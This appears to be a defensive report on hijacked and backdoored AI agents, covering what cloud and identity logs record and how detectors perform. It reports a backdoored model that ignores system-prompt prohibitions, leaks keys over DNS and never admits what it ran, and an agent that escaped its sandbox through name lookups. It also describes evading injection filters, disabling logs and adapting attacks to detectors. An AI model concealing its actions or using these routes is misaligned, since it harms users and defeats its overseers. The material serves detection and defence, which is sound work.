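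The attacker's server can also send back text that encourages the agent to ask the user for more details. When this text contained explicit instructions, one common filter let only 27% of it through. When the researchers trained another model to rewrite the instructions as harmless-looking facts, 81% got through. They estimate that five rounds of conversation would leak about eight of ten personal details if the user kept cooperating, and fewer than three if the chance of the user continuing fell to half. No users took part, and these estimates don't follow from the formula printed in the paper, so they are best treated as a rough illustration.

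*Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) describes a model that acts without trigger words, on the first turn of any conversation in which it has a shell tool for running commands on a computer. The model reads a password or key from the environment variables and sends it out through DNS, the system that finds the network address for a name such as `example.com`. Its command looks up a long name that contains the encoded secret and ends in the attacker's domain. Other servers forward the query to the attacker's name server, which records it.

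The attack can work inside a sandbox that blocks web access, because many sandboxes still allow name lookups. Behind a firewall that allowed only these lookups, the model completed the theft in five of six tests, each with a different format for tool calls. It also ran such commands in all 20 trials in which the system prompt forbade them. When the researchers asked what it had run, it never told them. The training took about three hours on one Apple computer.

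The trials used one small model, Qwen3-8B, and one fake key. The attack also depends on software that runs the model's first command without human approval. It failed when the container had no network or lacked the program the command used for DNS lookups. It also failed when the company's DNS server answered only for approved domains. Without a shell tool, the model didn't attempt the theft. A company can keep keys out of the environment variables, so the command finds nothing to steal. Scanning the downloaded file for malicious code would not help, because the file contains only numbers.

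Neither paper reports such a backdoor in a deployed product, and the similar backdoored agents that Haryati and Zychlinski discuss all come from research. People have put malicious code in model files on public sites, but that code runs when the file loads and does not depend on what the model has learned. Haryati and Zychlinski do describe a real use of the DNS route. In 2026, an OpenAI research agent that nobody had trained to be malicious used name lookups to get out of its sandbox and consult an outside chatbot.

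### From the test to a company's own agent

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on what a single-turn attack could achieve, because participants saw the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they needed. An outsider writing to the bicycle shop would have to guess both. But the rates are averages that include clumsy attempts by beginners, so they aren't an upper bound for an expert with a good attack. Someone attacking a widely sold product can also buy a copy and practise on it, as Radware in effect did with ChatGPT.

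According to the same paper, even low rates matter when an agent reads thousands of outside texts a day, but this holds only if enough of those texts are hostile. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, about eight pages in a million, an agent that read 10,000 random web pages a day would meet an injection roughly every twelve days, and very few of those injections are attempts to steal data. But a criminal targeting a particular company can send its agent 100 malicious emails in an afternoon.

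Permissions affect the damage more directly than they affect these rates. As in the GitHub demonstration, narrower access would have prevented the leak in Rall and colleagues' test even if the model had obeyed the attacker's instructions. A company may also grant an agent broader access than a test does. A benchmark that counts a misfiled email and a stolen customer database as one success each is a poor measure of how much a company could lose.

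User approval can stop an attack that has hijacked the model, but only if the user notices what is wrong. The competition scenarios deliberately used harmful actions that resembled the user's task. A user who asked for help with email might well approve a request to mark one message as read. A company therefore can't simply discount the attacks that a careful person would have refused.

Filters are even harder to account for, because their value depends on where they are used. In the study by Deep and colleagues, a simple program that blocked answers containing text from the system prompt stopped all 15,000 attacks. It worked because the exact text to block was known in advance. The bicycle shop's agent has to send customers their own addresses, so a filter there would have to check who is entitled to each record. The EchoLeak attack got past several filters because each had a gap. To measure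 how often attacks succeed against its own agent, a company has to test that agent with its real permissions, approvals and filters in place, using invented customer records, and give the testers time to learn from their failures.

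## What application and identity logs record and what they miss

A company investigating a real incident, unlike researchers running an experiment, has only what its services logged at the time. Most services log who used them and when, but fewer keep the text that hijacked an agent. Some useful records exist only if an administrator had already turned on logging for them.

### Copilot's audit record

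Microsoft 365 writes an audit record whenever an employee uses Copilot. Companies with auditing enabled get these records without further setup, according to Microsoft. Each record identifies the user, the time and the program in which they used Copilot, such as Word or Teams. It also lists the files, emails and other items Copilot used for its answer. For each item, it can show the sensitivity label, whether Copilot read or changed the item, and whether a company policy blocked access.

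Two fields concern attacks. One marks an item in which Microsoft detected an indirect prompt injection, and the other marks a prompt meant to get around the model's restrictions. A detected injection is a useful lead, but an item can also contain one that Microsoft missed. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's injection classifier, so a record of that attack would probably have shown no injection.

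Copilot's audit record contains an ID for each prompt and answer, but not the text. Microsoft stores the text in the user's mailbox, and Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes several ways for an administrator to retrieve it. An investigator needs the audit record to learn which files Copilot read and the mailbox copy to learn what the employee asked.

Audit records and stored conversations may be kept for different lengths of time. Microsoft keeps audit records for 180 days under its standard service and for a year under its premium service, where customers can extend the period to ten years. Administrators set how long stored conversations are kept. Microsoft's *Separate Retention policies for Copilots and AI Apps* (2026) announced a way to delete these conversations sooner than before.

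The audit record also doesn't show how the data left. In EchoLeak, it left when the employee's browser requested an image. The image's address would have been in the stored text of Copilot's answer, so an investigator who looked only at the list of files would have missed it.

Microsoft's log can also cover other companies' AI products, but only if the customer turns on a separate service and pays for each record. Without that service, the log may describe employees' use of Copilot in detail but omit their use of ChatGPT.

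### Model calls with and without the text

A company that builds its own agent often calls the model through a cloud provider. Amazon's Bedrock service offers two records of these calls, and only one contains the prompt.

CloudTrail, the general log of activity in an AWS account, records model calls without the prompt. The sample entry in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* shows the caller's identity and access key, the time, the model, the network address and the client software. CloudTrail records ordinary model calls by default, but customers have to set up permanent storage to keep more than the recent ones. It records calls to Bedrock's ready-made agents only if the customer asks for it and pays extra, so by default a company has a better record of calls to a bare model than of calls to an agent that can act.

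Model invocation logging records the prompt, but AWS leaves it off by default. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that it captures the full request and response, the caller's identity, and the amount of text sent and received. The log is stored in the customer's own account. Its listed fields do not include a network address, so an investigator would need this log to read the hostile ticket and CloudTrail to see where the call came from. Both logs contain a request ID, which should make it possible to match their entries.

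Bedrock also has a newer address for model calls, bedrock-mantle, which invocation logging doesn't currently cover. CloudTrail does cover it, but AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* warns that customers must switch on recording of model calls and that alerts written for the old address will miss activity at the new one. A company that moves its agent to the new address could lose its record of the agent's calls without noticing.

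The log still records requests to list the available models by default. If a thief with a stolen key first checked which models the key could use, as one did in the case Read and McCarthy tracked, the log might show that check but none of the expensive calls that followed.

Even a complete CloudTrail log can give an analyst the wrong number of model calls. When a model sends its answer piece by piece, AWS writes a second entry at the end with the amount of text processed, so counting every entry as a call counts these calls twice. Discarding the second entries fixes the count but loses the best clue to what the calls cost.

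The standard logs of Foundry, Microsoft's service for running models, also leave out inputs and outputs, according to Elastic's *Microsoft Foundry Integration*. A customer who wants them must put a separate gateway in front of the models, and Microsoft lists prompts and answers as optional in that gateway's log.

### Tool calls and MCP servers

The agent host can best connect a ticket with the database lookup it caused. OWASP's *Input threats* lists what a record of each tool call should contain: the tool's name, its arguments, the caller's identity, the target, whether a person approved the call, and an identifier shared by all steps of the task. The shared identifier is especially useful when an agent works on many tickets at once, because timestamps alone may not show which ticket led to which lookup.

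OWASP also recommends recording the source and time of every change to an agent's memory. In the MemGhost attack, an investigator could have used such a record to trace the false note back to the email. OWASP suggests keeping the model's stated reasoning too, but warns that this is also model output and may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

Not all products follow this advice. According to Red Canary, Claude Code and Gemini's command-line tool keep a history of prompts in files on the developer's computer. Malware there could delete or edit these files, so a company relying on them has to copy them elsewhere as they grow. OWASP also recommends keeping records of an agent's actions where the agent can't change them.

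Red Canary also advises companies to log activity at the MCP server and to test whether the log is detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent tried to do. The test is necessary because the server's author decides what the server logs. Even a good server log doesn't include the conversation, and it is poor evidence against the server itself. The developer of postmark-mcp, for example, had no reason to log the extra recipient.

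### Consents, sign-ins and tokens

Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, keeps two main logs. One of them, the audit log, records changes, such as when an employee or administrator consents to a new application, and which permissions the application received. At a company that uses Entra, a grant like the "Allow All" in the Vercel breach would appear there months before anyone misused it. The entry would look much like those created when other employees try a new product.

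The sign-in log has separate parts for people who sign in at a login page, software that renews its access on a person's behalf, and software that signs in under its own account. An administrator who checks only the first part will see little of what agents do. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) recommends searching the second part for activity in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents.

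Entra writes a sign-in entry when it issues or renews a token. When software later presents that token to a mail service or database, only that service can record the use. A thief who copies a valid token may therefore be able to use it until it expires without adding an entry to the sign-in log. Some other identity systems check a token at every use and can record each check.

Microsoft keeps both Entra logs for seven days on the free plan and 30 days on the paid ones, unless the customer exports them. Cloudflare learned of the Drift breach eleven days after the attacker's first login, so a seven-day log would no longer have included that login. Microsoft 365's separate audit log also records some logins and goes back further, so it is worth searching when the Entra entries have expired.

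| Record | On by default | Prompt text | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot audit record | Yes, if the company has auditing enabled | No | 180 days, or one year with the premium service |
| CloudTrail, model calls at Bedrock's older address | Yes | No | Recent events only, unless the customer sets up storage |
| CloudTrail, model calls at Bedrock's newer address | No | No | The customer decides |
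| Bedrock invocation logging | No | Yes | The customer decides |
| Entra sign-in and audit logs | Yes | No | 7 days free, 30 days paid |

### Agents that act as a user or as themselves

An agent can act on behalf of a user or under its own identity, and this affects whose name appears in the logs. According to Microsoft, an agent that acts for a user needs both its own authorisation and the user's consent. It can then access only what the user can access, but services may record its actions under the user's name, a problem that also arises with ServiceNow's agents.

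The bicycle shop's agent acts under its own identity. The database log records its lookups under "support-agent", so nobody will mistake them for an employee's. But the agent has the same access whichever customer it is helping. Microsoft also lets companies give an agent its own user account, for systems that accept only users. Without a further label, such an agent could look like an employee in the logs.

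Microsoft's Entra Agent ID provides that label. Agents still appear among applications, software accounts or users, depending on their type, but a property called agentType now identifies them, and a new filter shows only their sign-ins. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* points out that existing alerts do not recognise the new values, so companies have to update their monitoring to benefit.

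Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports that access rules aimed at an agent's identity don't cover what the agent does on a user's behalf. Entra applies the rules for the user to that traffic. An administrator who writes a rule for an agent may wrongly assume it covers everything the agent does.

A company can get a similar separation on AWS by giving each agent its own role, since the invocation log records the role behind every call. The company can also tag calls with a team or project name, but the role is better evidence because the caller supplies the tags, and a thief with a stolen key could copy a legitimate team's tag.

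Agent identities help a company that doesn't know what its agents are doing, but they help much less against hijacking. Identity logs show which agent used a credential, and sometimes for which user. They have no entry for an outsider who hijacks an agent through text it reads, because the outsider never signs in.

### The hijacked support agent in the logs

Suppose a stranger's ticket gets the bicycle shop's agent to look up 200 customers and email their details to the ticket's author. The shop has good logging but doesn't store prompts. Its logs might contain these lines, which are invented:

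```
11:20:02 tickets        id=7741 from=stranger@mail.example action=created
11:20:03 agent-host     run=551 tool=read_ticket ticket=7741 result=ok
11:20:04 model-calls    caller=support-agent ip=203.0.113.24 tokens_in=2140 tokens_out=58
11:20:05 agent-host     run=551 tool=find_customer query=all result=200_records
11:20:05 mcp-customers  tool=find_customer query=all result=200_records
11:20:05 identity       identity=support-agent credential=oauth-7f3a result=accepted ip=203.0.113.24 scope=customers.read
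11:20:05 customer-db    actor=support-agent action=read records=200 fields=name,email,address
11:20:07 model-calls    caller=support-agent ip=203.0.113.24 tokens_in=14900 tokens_out=9800
11:22:40 agent-host     run=551 tool=send_email to=stranger@mail.example result=ok
11:22:40 mail           from=support@shop.example to=stranger@mail.example bytes=41200 status=sent
```

The identity log entry matches the one for Ruth's lookup except for its time, so a team that watched only that log would have nothing to investigate.

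The mail log also looks almost normal, because the agent always replies to the person who opened the ticket, and only the message size is unusual. The model-call log shows a very long answer for a support email, but some real customers need long answers. The database log entry is the most suspicious, because the agent normally reads one record at a time.

The agent host's log connects these signs because it records all three tool calls under run 551, which began with ticket 7741. An investigator can then open the ticket and read the stranger's instructions. Without the host's log, they would have to match log entries by time, which is hard if the agent was handling thirty other tickets in those minutes.

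A more patient attacker could send 200 tickets and ask for one customer's record in each. Each database log entry would then show a single record, and each email would be short. The remaining clue would be a mismatch between the customer in the record and the person who wrote the ticket. Finding it means comparing the ticket system with the database log, and some mismatches would be innocent, such as a customer writing from a work address.

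### The same shop with a stolen token

Now suppose a thief copies the agent's token and queries the database directly at night:

```
03:12:40 identity       identity=support-agent credential=oauth-7f3a result=accepted ip=198.51.100.7 client=python-script scope=customers.read
03:12:41 customer-db    actor=support-agent action=read records=5000 fields=name,email,address,orders
```

Here the identity log does show a new IP address and new client software, although the credential is the same. The IP address is the better clue, since client names are easy to fake. CloudTrail also records both fields for model calls, so its entries can reveal a stolen model key in the same way. For calls to Bedrock's newer endpoint, the entries also show whether the caller used a bearer token, a credential that works for anyone who has a copy.

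A thief who had broken into the agent's own server could also match the address. The best evidence would then be a database record of 5,000 records being read with no matching tool call in the agent host's log. There would also be no ticket or model call associated with the query. The shop can make this comparison only if its host log is complete and its clocks are synchronized.

A company that buys its agent from a vendor may not be able to compare the logs. Drift's customers could see queries in their own Salesforce accounts, but the records of what the chat agent was doing belonged to Salesloft.

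### Copilot answers with no file in the log

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio was testing a product that relied on Copilot's audit records when he noticed that some were incomplete. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, Copilot gave the summary but the record didn't name the file.

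When a user reads a file through Copilot, the log doesn't record it as an ordinary file access by that user. Korman thinks this is correct, since the user didn't open the file. But when the Copilot record was incomplete, an investigator had no ordinary access entry to check instead. An employee planning to leave for a competitor could have read confidential files this way without the files' names appearing in the log.

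Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft, which told him on 2 August that it would release a full fix on 17 August. Microsoft said it would not issue a CVE, the public identifier for a vulnerability, because customers had nothing to install. It had issued one for EchoLeak two months earlier, although customers had nothing to install then either. Microsoft then gave a different reason, that it had rated this flaw "important" rather than "critical". Korman accepts that this follows Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy. On 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers.

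Korman has the stronger argument. Customers got the fix without doing anything, but they still needed to know that some older records could be incomplete. A hospital or bank may have to show who read a file, and a repair in August can't restore an entry missing from June. Korman also says the fault could happen by chance, because he first noticed it without trying to cause it. His conclusion that any company using Copilot "probably" has a wrong log goes further than his evidence, since he gives no figure for how often the fault happened.

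Microsoft also had an earlier warning. Michael Bargury, Zenity's technology chief, showed the problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. In a single independent test after the fix, Office 365 IT Pros asked Copilot for a summary without a link, and this time the record listed the files.

The flaw may also have kept EchoLeak's hostile email out of audit records, if an instruction hidden in an email had the same effect as one from the user. The email contained an instruction never to refer to it, similar to the request that left Korman's records incomplete. Microsoft told Aim Labs that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and it may have based this on internal records that customers can't see. Customers checking their own logs would have had less reason to be confident of this.

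### Unrecorded changes to agents

Datadog Security Labs found another gap in August 2025, in Microsoft's audit log for Copilot Studio. Datadog changed agents in ways that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, waited 24 hours for delayed entries, and found that four kinds of change were missing. These included removing an agent's login requirement and switching off the separate log of its conversations.

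An attacker with permission to edit an agent could have combined these changes: opened the agent to anonymous visitors, turned off its conversation log, published the new version and then asked it for company data from outside. Microsoft would not have written a Copilot audit record of the visits either, because it does so only for signed-in users. This matters to any company that puts a Copilot Studio agent on a public website, where anonymous conversations are normal.

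Microsoft rated the gap important and fixed it by early October. In November, Datadog found that two of the four kinds of change were again missing from the logs or appeared only sometimes. Microsoft worked on a further fix, but said in March 2026 that it could not reproduce the remaining fault. Datadog, which sells software that monitors these logs, describes a possible attack, not a known theft. An administrator can easily check for such gaps by changing a setting on a test agent every few months and confirming that the expected log entry arrives.

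Attackers can also disable or redirect a working log. Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* raises an alert when someone deletes the settings for Bedrock's prompt log or sends the log to different storage. A redirected log is harder to notice because the settings page still shows logging as switched on.

### Leaks outside the company's view

A company can log everything on its own systems and still miss a leak from someone else's servers. In Radware's ShadowLeak demonstration, the mail provider might have recorded that ChatGPT read the inbox, which the user had allowed. But the data leaked in a request from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's server, and only OpenAI could have recorded that request as it went out.

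Microsoft's paid audit of outside AI products can't close this gap. For products that a company hasn't formally connected, the audit relies on browser or network monitoring. That monitoring captures what an employee sends to ChatGPT but would not capture a web page that ChatGPT opens from OpenAI's servers.

Connections between two outside services, such as Drift and Salesforce, cause a similar problem, because the customer depends on what those services record. Microsoft has begun to offer a log of its own services signing in to one another, but the log does not cover sign-ins between services that other companies run.

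Some connectors copy a company's files to the AI provider in advance, which leaves even less for the customer to see. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* distinguishes these from connectors that fetch a file when a user asks for it. SharePoint can record each of those fetches, but if the provider already has a copy, SharePoint can record only the copying and not the later questions that use the file. An administrator might see that the connector read a salary list in May and have no sign that a hijacked agent used it in September.

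In its paper, Microsoft recommends that providers log which files their tools read, what the tools store and who made each request, and let customers export those logs. The advice is sound, though Microsoft also uses the paper to argue for buying Copilot. It praises Copilot's auditing, but its tests covered which files each product could read, not what the logs recorded. Customers should ask any provider, including Microsoft, for a sample log before connecting their files.

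### Whether to store full prompts

The strongest argument for storing prompts is that they contain the text of the attack. The bicycle shop could find the hostile instructions because its ticket system kept the ticket. But a web page may change an hour after an agent reads it, and an attacker can delete a comment from a public project, so the stored prompt may be the only copy. The prompt also shows exactly which records were in the agent's context, so the company knows which customers to warn.

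Red Canary recommends routing all model requests through a central proxy that logs them, and collecting prompt histories from developers' computers. Without these records, a company may know that its agent did something strange but never learn why, which makes it hard to prevent a repeat.

But a full prompt log also collects sensitive data in one place. In the hijacking above, it would contain all 200 stolen customer records, and in normal use it would build up a second copy of the customer database. Coding agents add passwords to the log. The thief who broke into Cursor's storage found working credentials in old agent sessions, and intruders at AI hosting firms have copied prompts for months.

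Such a store may also be easier to read than the systems its contents came from. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Launches the Copilot Interaction Export API* (2025) explains that software with a single permission can retrieve stored Copilot conversations. Security products need this access, but anyone who stole such a product's credentials would have it too. A simple mistake can also expose the log, and Datadog's *Bedrock model invocation logging should be enabled* tells customers to check that theirs isn't in publicly accessible storage.

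Keeping these records also creates legal risk. Office 365 IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave, which warns that the other side in a lawsuit could demand files because the records show that Copilot used them. Employees may also object to their employer keeping every question they ask. Microsoft's option to delete AI conversations sooner helps with both problems, but a company that deletes them after a week will have no text to search if it discovers a breach after a month.

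OWASP's compromise is to store summaries or hashes of sensitive values. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text, and the same text always gives the same code. The shop could store the hash of each email recipient and later check whether it matched a suspect's address. But a thief with a list of likely addresses can hash them all and compare, so the protection is limited. An investigator also can't use a hash to read an instruction nobody has seen before.

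For an agent like the bicycle shop's, it would be better to log text from outsiders differently from the company's own data. The host could keep the full text of tickets and web pages, where an injection would be, and replace customer records with their record numbers. An investigator could then read the attack and look up the affected customers in the database, while anyone who stole the log would get the tickets but not the customer table. The host would also need to replace customer records in the model's answers, since the agent copies them into its emails.

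This separation is harder for a coding agent, because passwords can turn up in any file it reads. A company could scan that text for credentials before storing it, keep it for only a few months in an account the agent can't reach, and allow few people to open it. It could keep records of the tool calls, without their contents, for much longer, since they take up little space and reveal far less.

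## Tests of detection from logs

A company that keeps good logs still has to find the few suspicious sessions among the ordinary ones. Detection software usually looks for known signs of an attack, compares an account's activity with its past activity, or checks whether an agent's actions fit its task. Each approach would flag the hijacking through ticket 7741 at the bicycle shop, in which the agent looked up 200 customers and emailed their details to a stranger.

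### How each approach decides

A fixed rule raises an alert when a log entry meets a condition written in advance. For example, the shop might set an alert for when the support agent reads more than 20 customer records while handling one ticket. The agent read 200, so this rule would raise an alert, and an analyst could see at once why. But an attacker who asks for only one record per ticket would not trigger it.

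*Access tokens strike again, the Salesloft Drift breach* (2025), by the identity security vendor SlashID, includes a Salesforce rule that flags any API event returning more than 10,000 rows, because normal integrations fetch dozens or hundreds. SlashID also recommends alerts on unusual client names and on logins from Tor or Amazon addresses. Amazon hosted Drift itself, so an alert on every Amazon address would probably have flagged Drift's legitimate logins too.

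Software that compares an account's current activity with its past activity doesn't require anyone to choose a limit. If the agent has read one record for most tickets and never more than four, reading 200 records is far outside its usual range, and so is reading 15, which the fixed rule would have allowed. The software would also raise a false alarm when the shop recalls a faulty brake and has the agent look up every buyer.

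Darktrace, a security company that sells this kind of software, reports that this approach worked on a real theft. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes a customer whose account logged in through Drift on 17 August 2025 while its user was active elsewhere. The login came from a DigitalOcean address that was rare for that account and also appears in Cloudflare's timeline. Comparing the login with the account's other activity required no knowledge of the campaign, which Google made public nine days later.

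The third approach compares each action with the request. AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall, uses a second model to check the user's request and the agent's actions so far for signs that the latest step serves some other purpose. In the shop, the task is to answer a question about a late delivery. Looking up the sender's order fits that task, but searching for all customers does not, so the search would trigger an alert before the agent sends the email. The check could also catch the patient attacker, because looking up Ruth's record doesn't fit a ticket from someone else.

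The shop's own instructions would have to define the task for the checker, because the ticket contains the customer's request but is also where the attacker writes. If the checker treated the whole ticket as the request, gathering other customers' records would count as part of the task.

AgentArmor, a system from ByteDance (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), turns an agent's run into a graph that shows which text led to which tool call and how data moved between them. It then checks the graph against rules, for example that untrusted text must not control a trusted action. In the shop's graph, the instruction to search for all customers would trace back to a stranger's ticket. A language model infers many of these links, so the graph can be wrong.

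*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that combines the approaches. It first compares an action with features of recorded runs. If the result is ambiguous, it checks whether the action's details come from trusted sources, and a model judges any remaining cases against the user's intent. One suspicious pattern is an email agent forwarding a message and then deleting it, which may be an attacker's attempt to remove the evidence.

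### Results on agent traces

A trace is the record of an agent's steps during a task. Most published tests use traces from simulated applications or ones generated by a model, because companies rarely share real traces. The false-alarm rates in the table are the share of harmless traces that were wrongly flagged. The TraceAegis paper does not state these rates, so they are calculated from its precision and catch rates.

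| Detector | Tester | Traces | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentArmor, agent on GPT-4o | Its makers, Wang and colleagues | Simulated applications (AgentDojo) | 93% | 2–3% |
| AgentArmor, agent on GPT-4o-mini | Its makers | AgentDojo | 85% | 8% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | Its makers | Generated, clinic | 96% | About 3% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | Its makers | Generated, purchasing | 93% | About 7% |
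| TraceAegis | Its makers | Real company system, planted attacks | 94% | Not reported |
| AlignmentCheck | Its maker, Meta | Meta's own benchmark | Over 80% | Under 4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | Outside researchers | AgentDojo | 90% | 17% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | Outside researchers | Generated (AgentDrift) | 85% | 22% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Outside researchers | AgentDojo | 88% | 4% |
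| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Outside researchers | AgentDrift | 87% | 31% |

When the agent ran on GPT-4o, AgentArmor caught only 40% of the attacks that AgentDojo calls "direct", which is below its average. Wang and colleagues explain that the user in these cases had told the agent to carry out the instructions in a text, and the attacker's command was among them. AgentArmor can forbid agents from following any instructions in files, which catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work.

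TraceAegis, a system built by researchers at the National University of Singapore and the Chinese company Ant Group, learns the normal order of tool calls from past runs (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025). It also uses a model to summarise the conditions under which each step normally happens. A clinic's agent that sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would break such a condition even if it made its calls in a familiar order. The researchers generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each of two invented agents. The results depended heavily on which model applied the rules. With the smaller Gemma 3, TraceAegis caught 93% of abnormal clinic traces, but its precision implies false alarms on about 36% of the normal ones.

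Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on logs from a technology company's production system that looks for vulnerabilities in software. The company's testers planted the attacks. In one, hidden text in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified the findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such altered sequences. This test is the closest in the table to real use, but without a false-alarm rate, nobody can tell how many normal runs an analyst would also have had to check.

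Meta's figures for AlignmentCheck come from *LlamaFirewall* (2025). In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) ran AlignmentCheck's released prompt on other traces with two models they chose. The catch rate held up, but the false alarm rate ranged from 4% to 31%. They did not test the complete product, so the difference doesn't refute Meta's result, but it does show that a company should measure false alarms on its own agents before relying on a published rate.

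Simpler detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained did much worse when the data changed. After training on AgentDrift, none did better than chance at ranking hijacked AgentDojo traces above harmless ones. Some had scored nearly perfectly on AgentDrift because they learned quirks of how its traces were generated. For example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training traces but only 5% of the attacked ones. Searching for five fixed attack phrases separates hijacked AgentDojo traces from harmless ones almost perfectly, but that search would fail against an attacker who writes a new phrase.

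When the researchers hid all the tool names from one simple detector, its false alarms rose from 19% to 66% of harmless traces. A company that adds connectors every month could see a smaller increase, since some tools would be new to the detector.

Reading the content of tool calls seems to improve detection considerably. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MCP traffic, detectors that read only metadata scored about 0.64, and adding the arguments and responses raised this above 0.89. This is a reason to keep some text in the logs despite the risk to privacy. But the paper also found that scores can rise by up to 26 percentage points when similar tasks appear in both the training and the test data, because the detector can memorise the tasks.

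### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of these tests used attacks that existed before the researchers built the detector. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead designed attacks against 12 published defences. Some of these defences protect against injections and others against users seeking harmful answers. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

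Four of the 12 were detectors that screen text for signs of an attack. An automated search rewrote each attack using the detector's verdict and confidence score. The rewritten attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office instructions, as the EchoLeak email did. Nasr and colleagues still consider such detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

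These results don't carry over directly to detectors that check an agent's actions. An attacker can keep rewording an email, but to steal customer records they must get the agent to read the records and send them somewhere. An attacker also can't normally see a company's alerts, whereas the researchers' search received the detector's score after every attempt. But one of the 12 defences, MELON, does compare tool calls. It runs the agent a second time without the user's request, and if the same calls appear, it treats them as caused by outside text. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% when they did.

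An attacker may not need a clever search to evade a poorly trained detector. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of filler to the injected text, one detector's catch rate fell from 77% to 3%. The detector had learned that tool responses in attacked sessions tended to be short. They did not check whether the longer text would still have hijacked an agent. Of the eleven earlier detector evaluations they reviewed, only one included attackers who adapted.

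Later studies have mostly confirmed that tests with fixed attacks understate the risk. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reported that the most robust model it tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but only 66% at the largest budget. That study tested models, not log detectors, but 150 attempts on a company's own agent would leave records in its logs unless the attacker practised on another copy.

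One defence, Progent, did hold up in a small test. It uses rules outside the model to restrict which tool calls an agent may make. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found that it cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an attack written with the defence in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They used a weak model and a single handwritten attack, and they describe the result as one data point. Progent blocks actions instead of detecting attackers, so the result doesn't show that a log detector would hold up.

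An adaptive attack can also fail because the attacker is weak. *RAISED* (2026) tested its own defence with an automated attack, but in most configurations the attack never received a signal it could learn from. The paper therefore does not treat the attack's failure as evidence that the defence is robust.

### Why most alerts can be false

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions and attackers hijack ten of them. A detector that catches 90% of hijackings and raises false alarms on 0.1% of harmless sessions would produce nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. An analyst who spent five minutes on each alert would need about 84 hours to check them all, and the detector would still have missed one hijacking.

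Precision is the share of alerts that flag real attacks. If *r* is the share of sessions that attackers hijack, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, precision is *rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*). When *r* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *c*. In the example, raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% adds one true alert, while halving the false-alarm rate removes about 500 false ones.

The invented detector is also much better than the ones in the table. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, roughly AgentArmor's best result, it would give about nine true alerts and 20,000 false ones. *ADR* (2026), which describes a detection system for companies, uses a test set in which 13.9% of tasks are malicious and calls this a realistic balance for a business. That share seems far too high for an ordinary support agent. In the eleven evaluations Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or other anomalies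 made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. They calculated that if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, one apparently good detector would give 12 false alerts for each true one.

The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless session. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of those included in the benchmark as difficult cases. A company whose staff often do unusual work should expect more false alarms than one with a steady routine.

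A second signal can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose the company checks each alert for something odd in the identity log, such as a new address, and this check keeps 80% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. About seven true and ten false alerts remain, few enough for an analyst to review in an afternoon, but the company misses two more hijackings, for a total of three.

This calculation assumes that the first detector and the identity check raise false alarms independently, which may well be wrong. When a vendor releases a new version of an agent, it may call different tools and connect from new servers on the same day, and both will then fire on harmless sessions. If the identity check kept 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%, about 200 false alerts would remain alongside the seven true ones.

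The 80% figure is even less reliable because it depends on how the attackers got in. A thief with a stolen token may connect from an unfamiliar address, but an agent hijacked through a ticket uses its normal account from its normal server. If all nine true alerts came from hostile tickets, the identity check might discard all of them and leave the analyst with ten false alerts. The company should therefore use identity signals to find stolen credentials, but not require one before investigating a suspicious tool call.

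Even a stolen token may leave no new login event, as SlashID notes, though Cloudflare and Darktrace's customers did have logins to examine.

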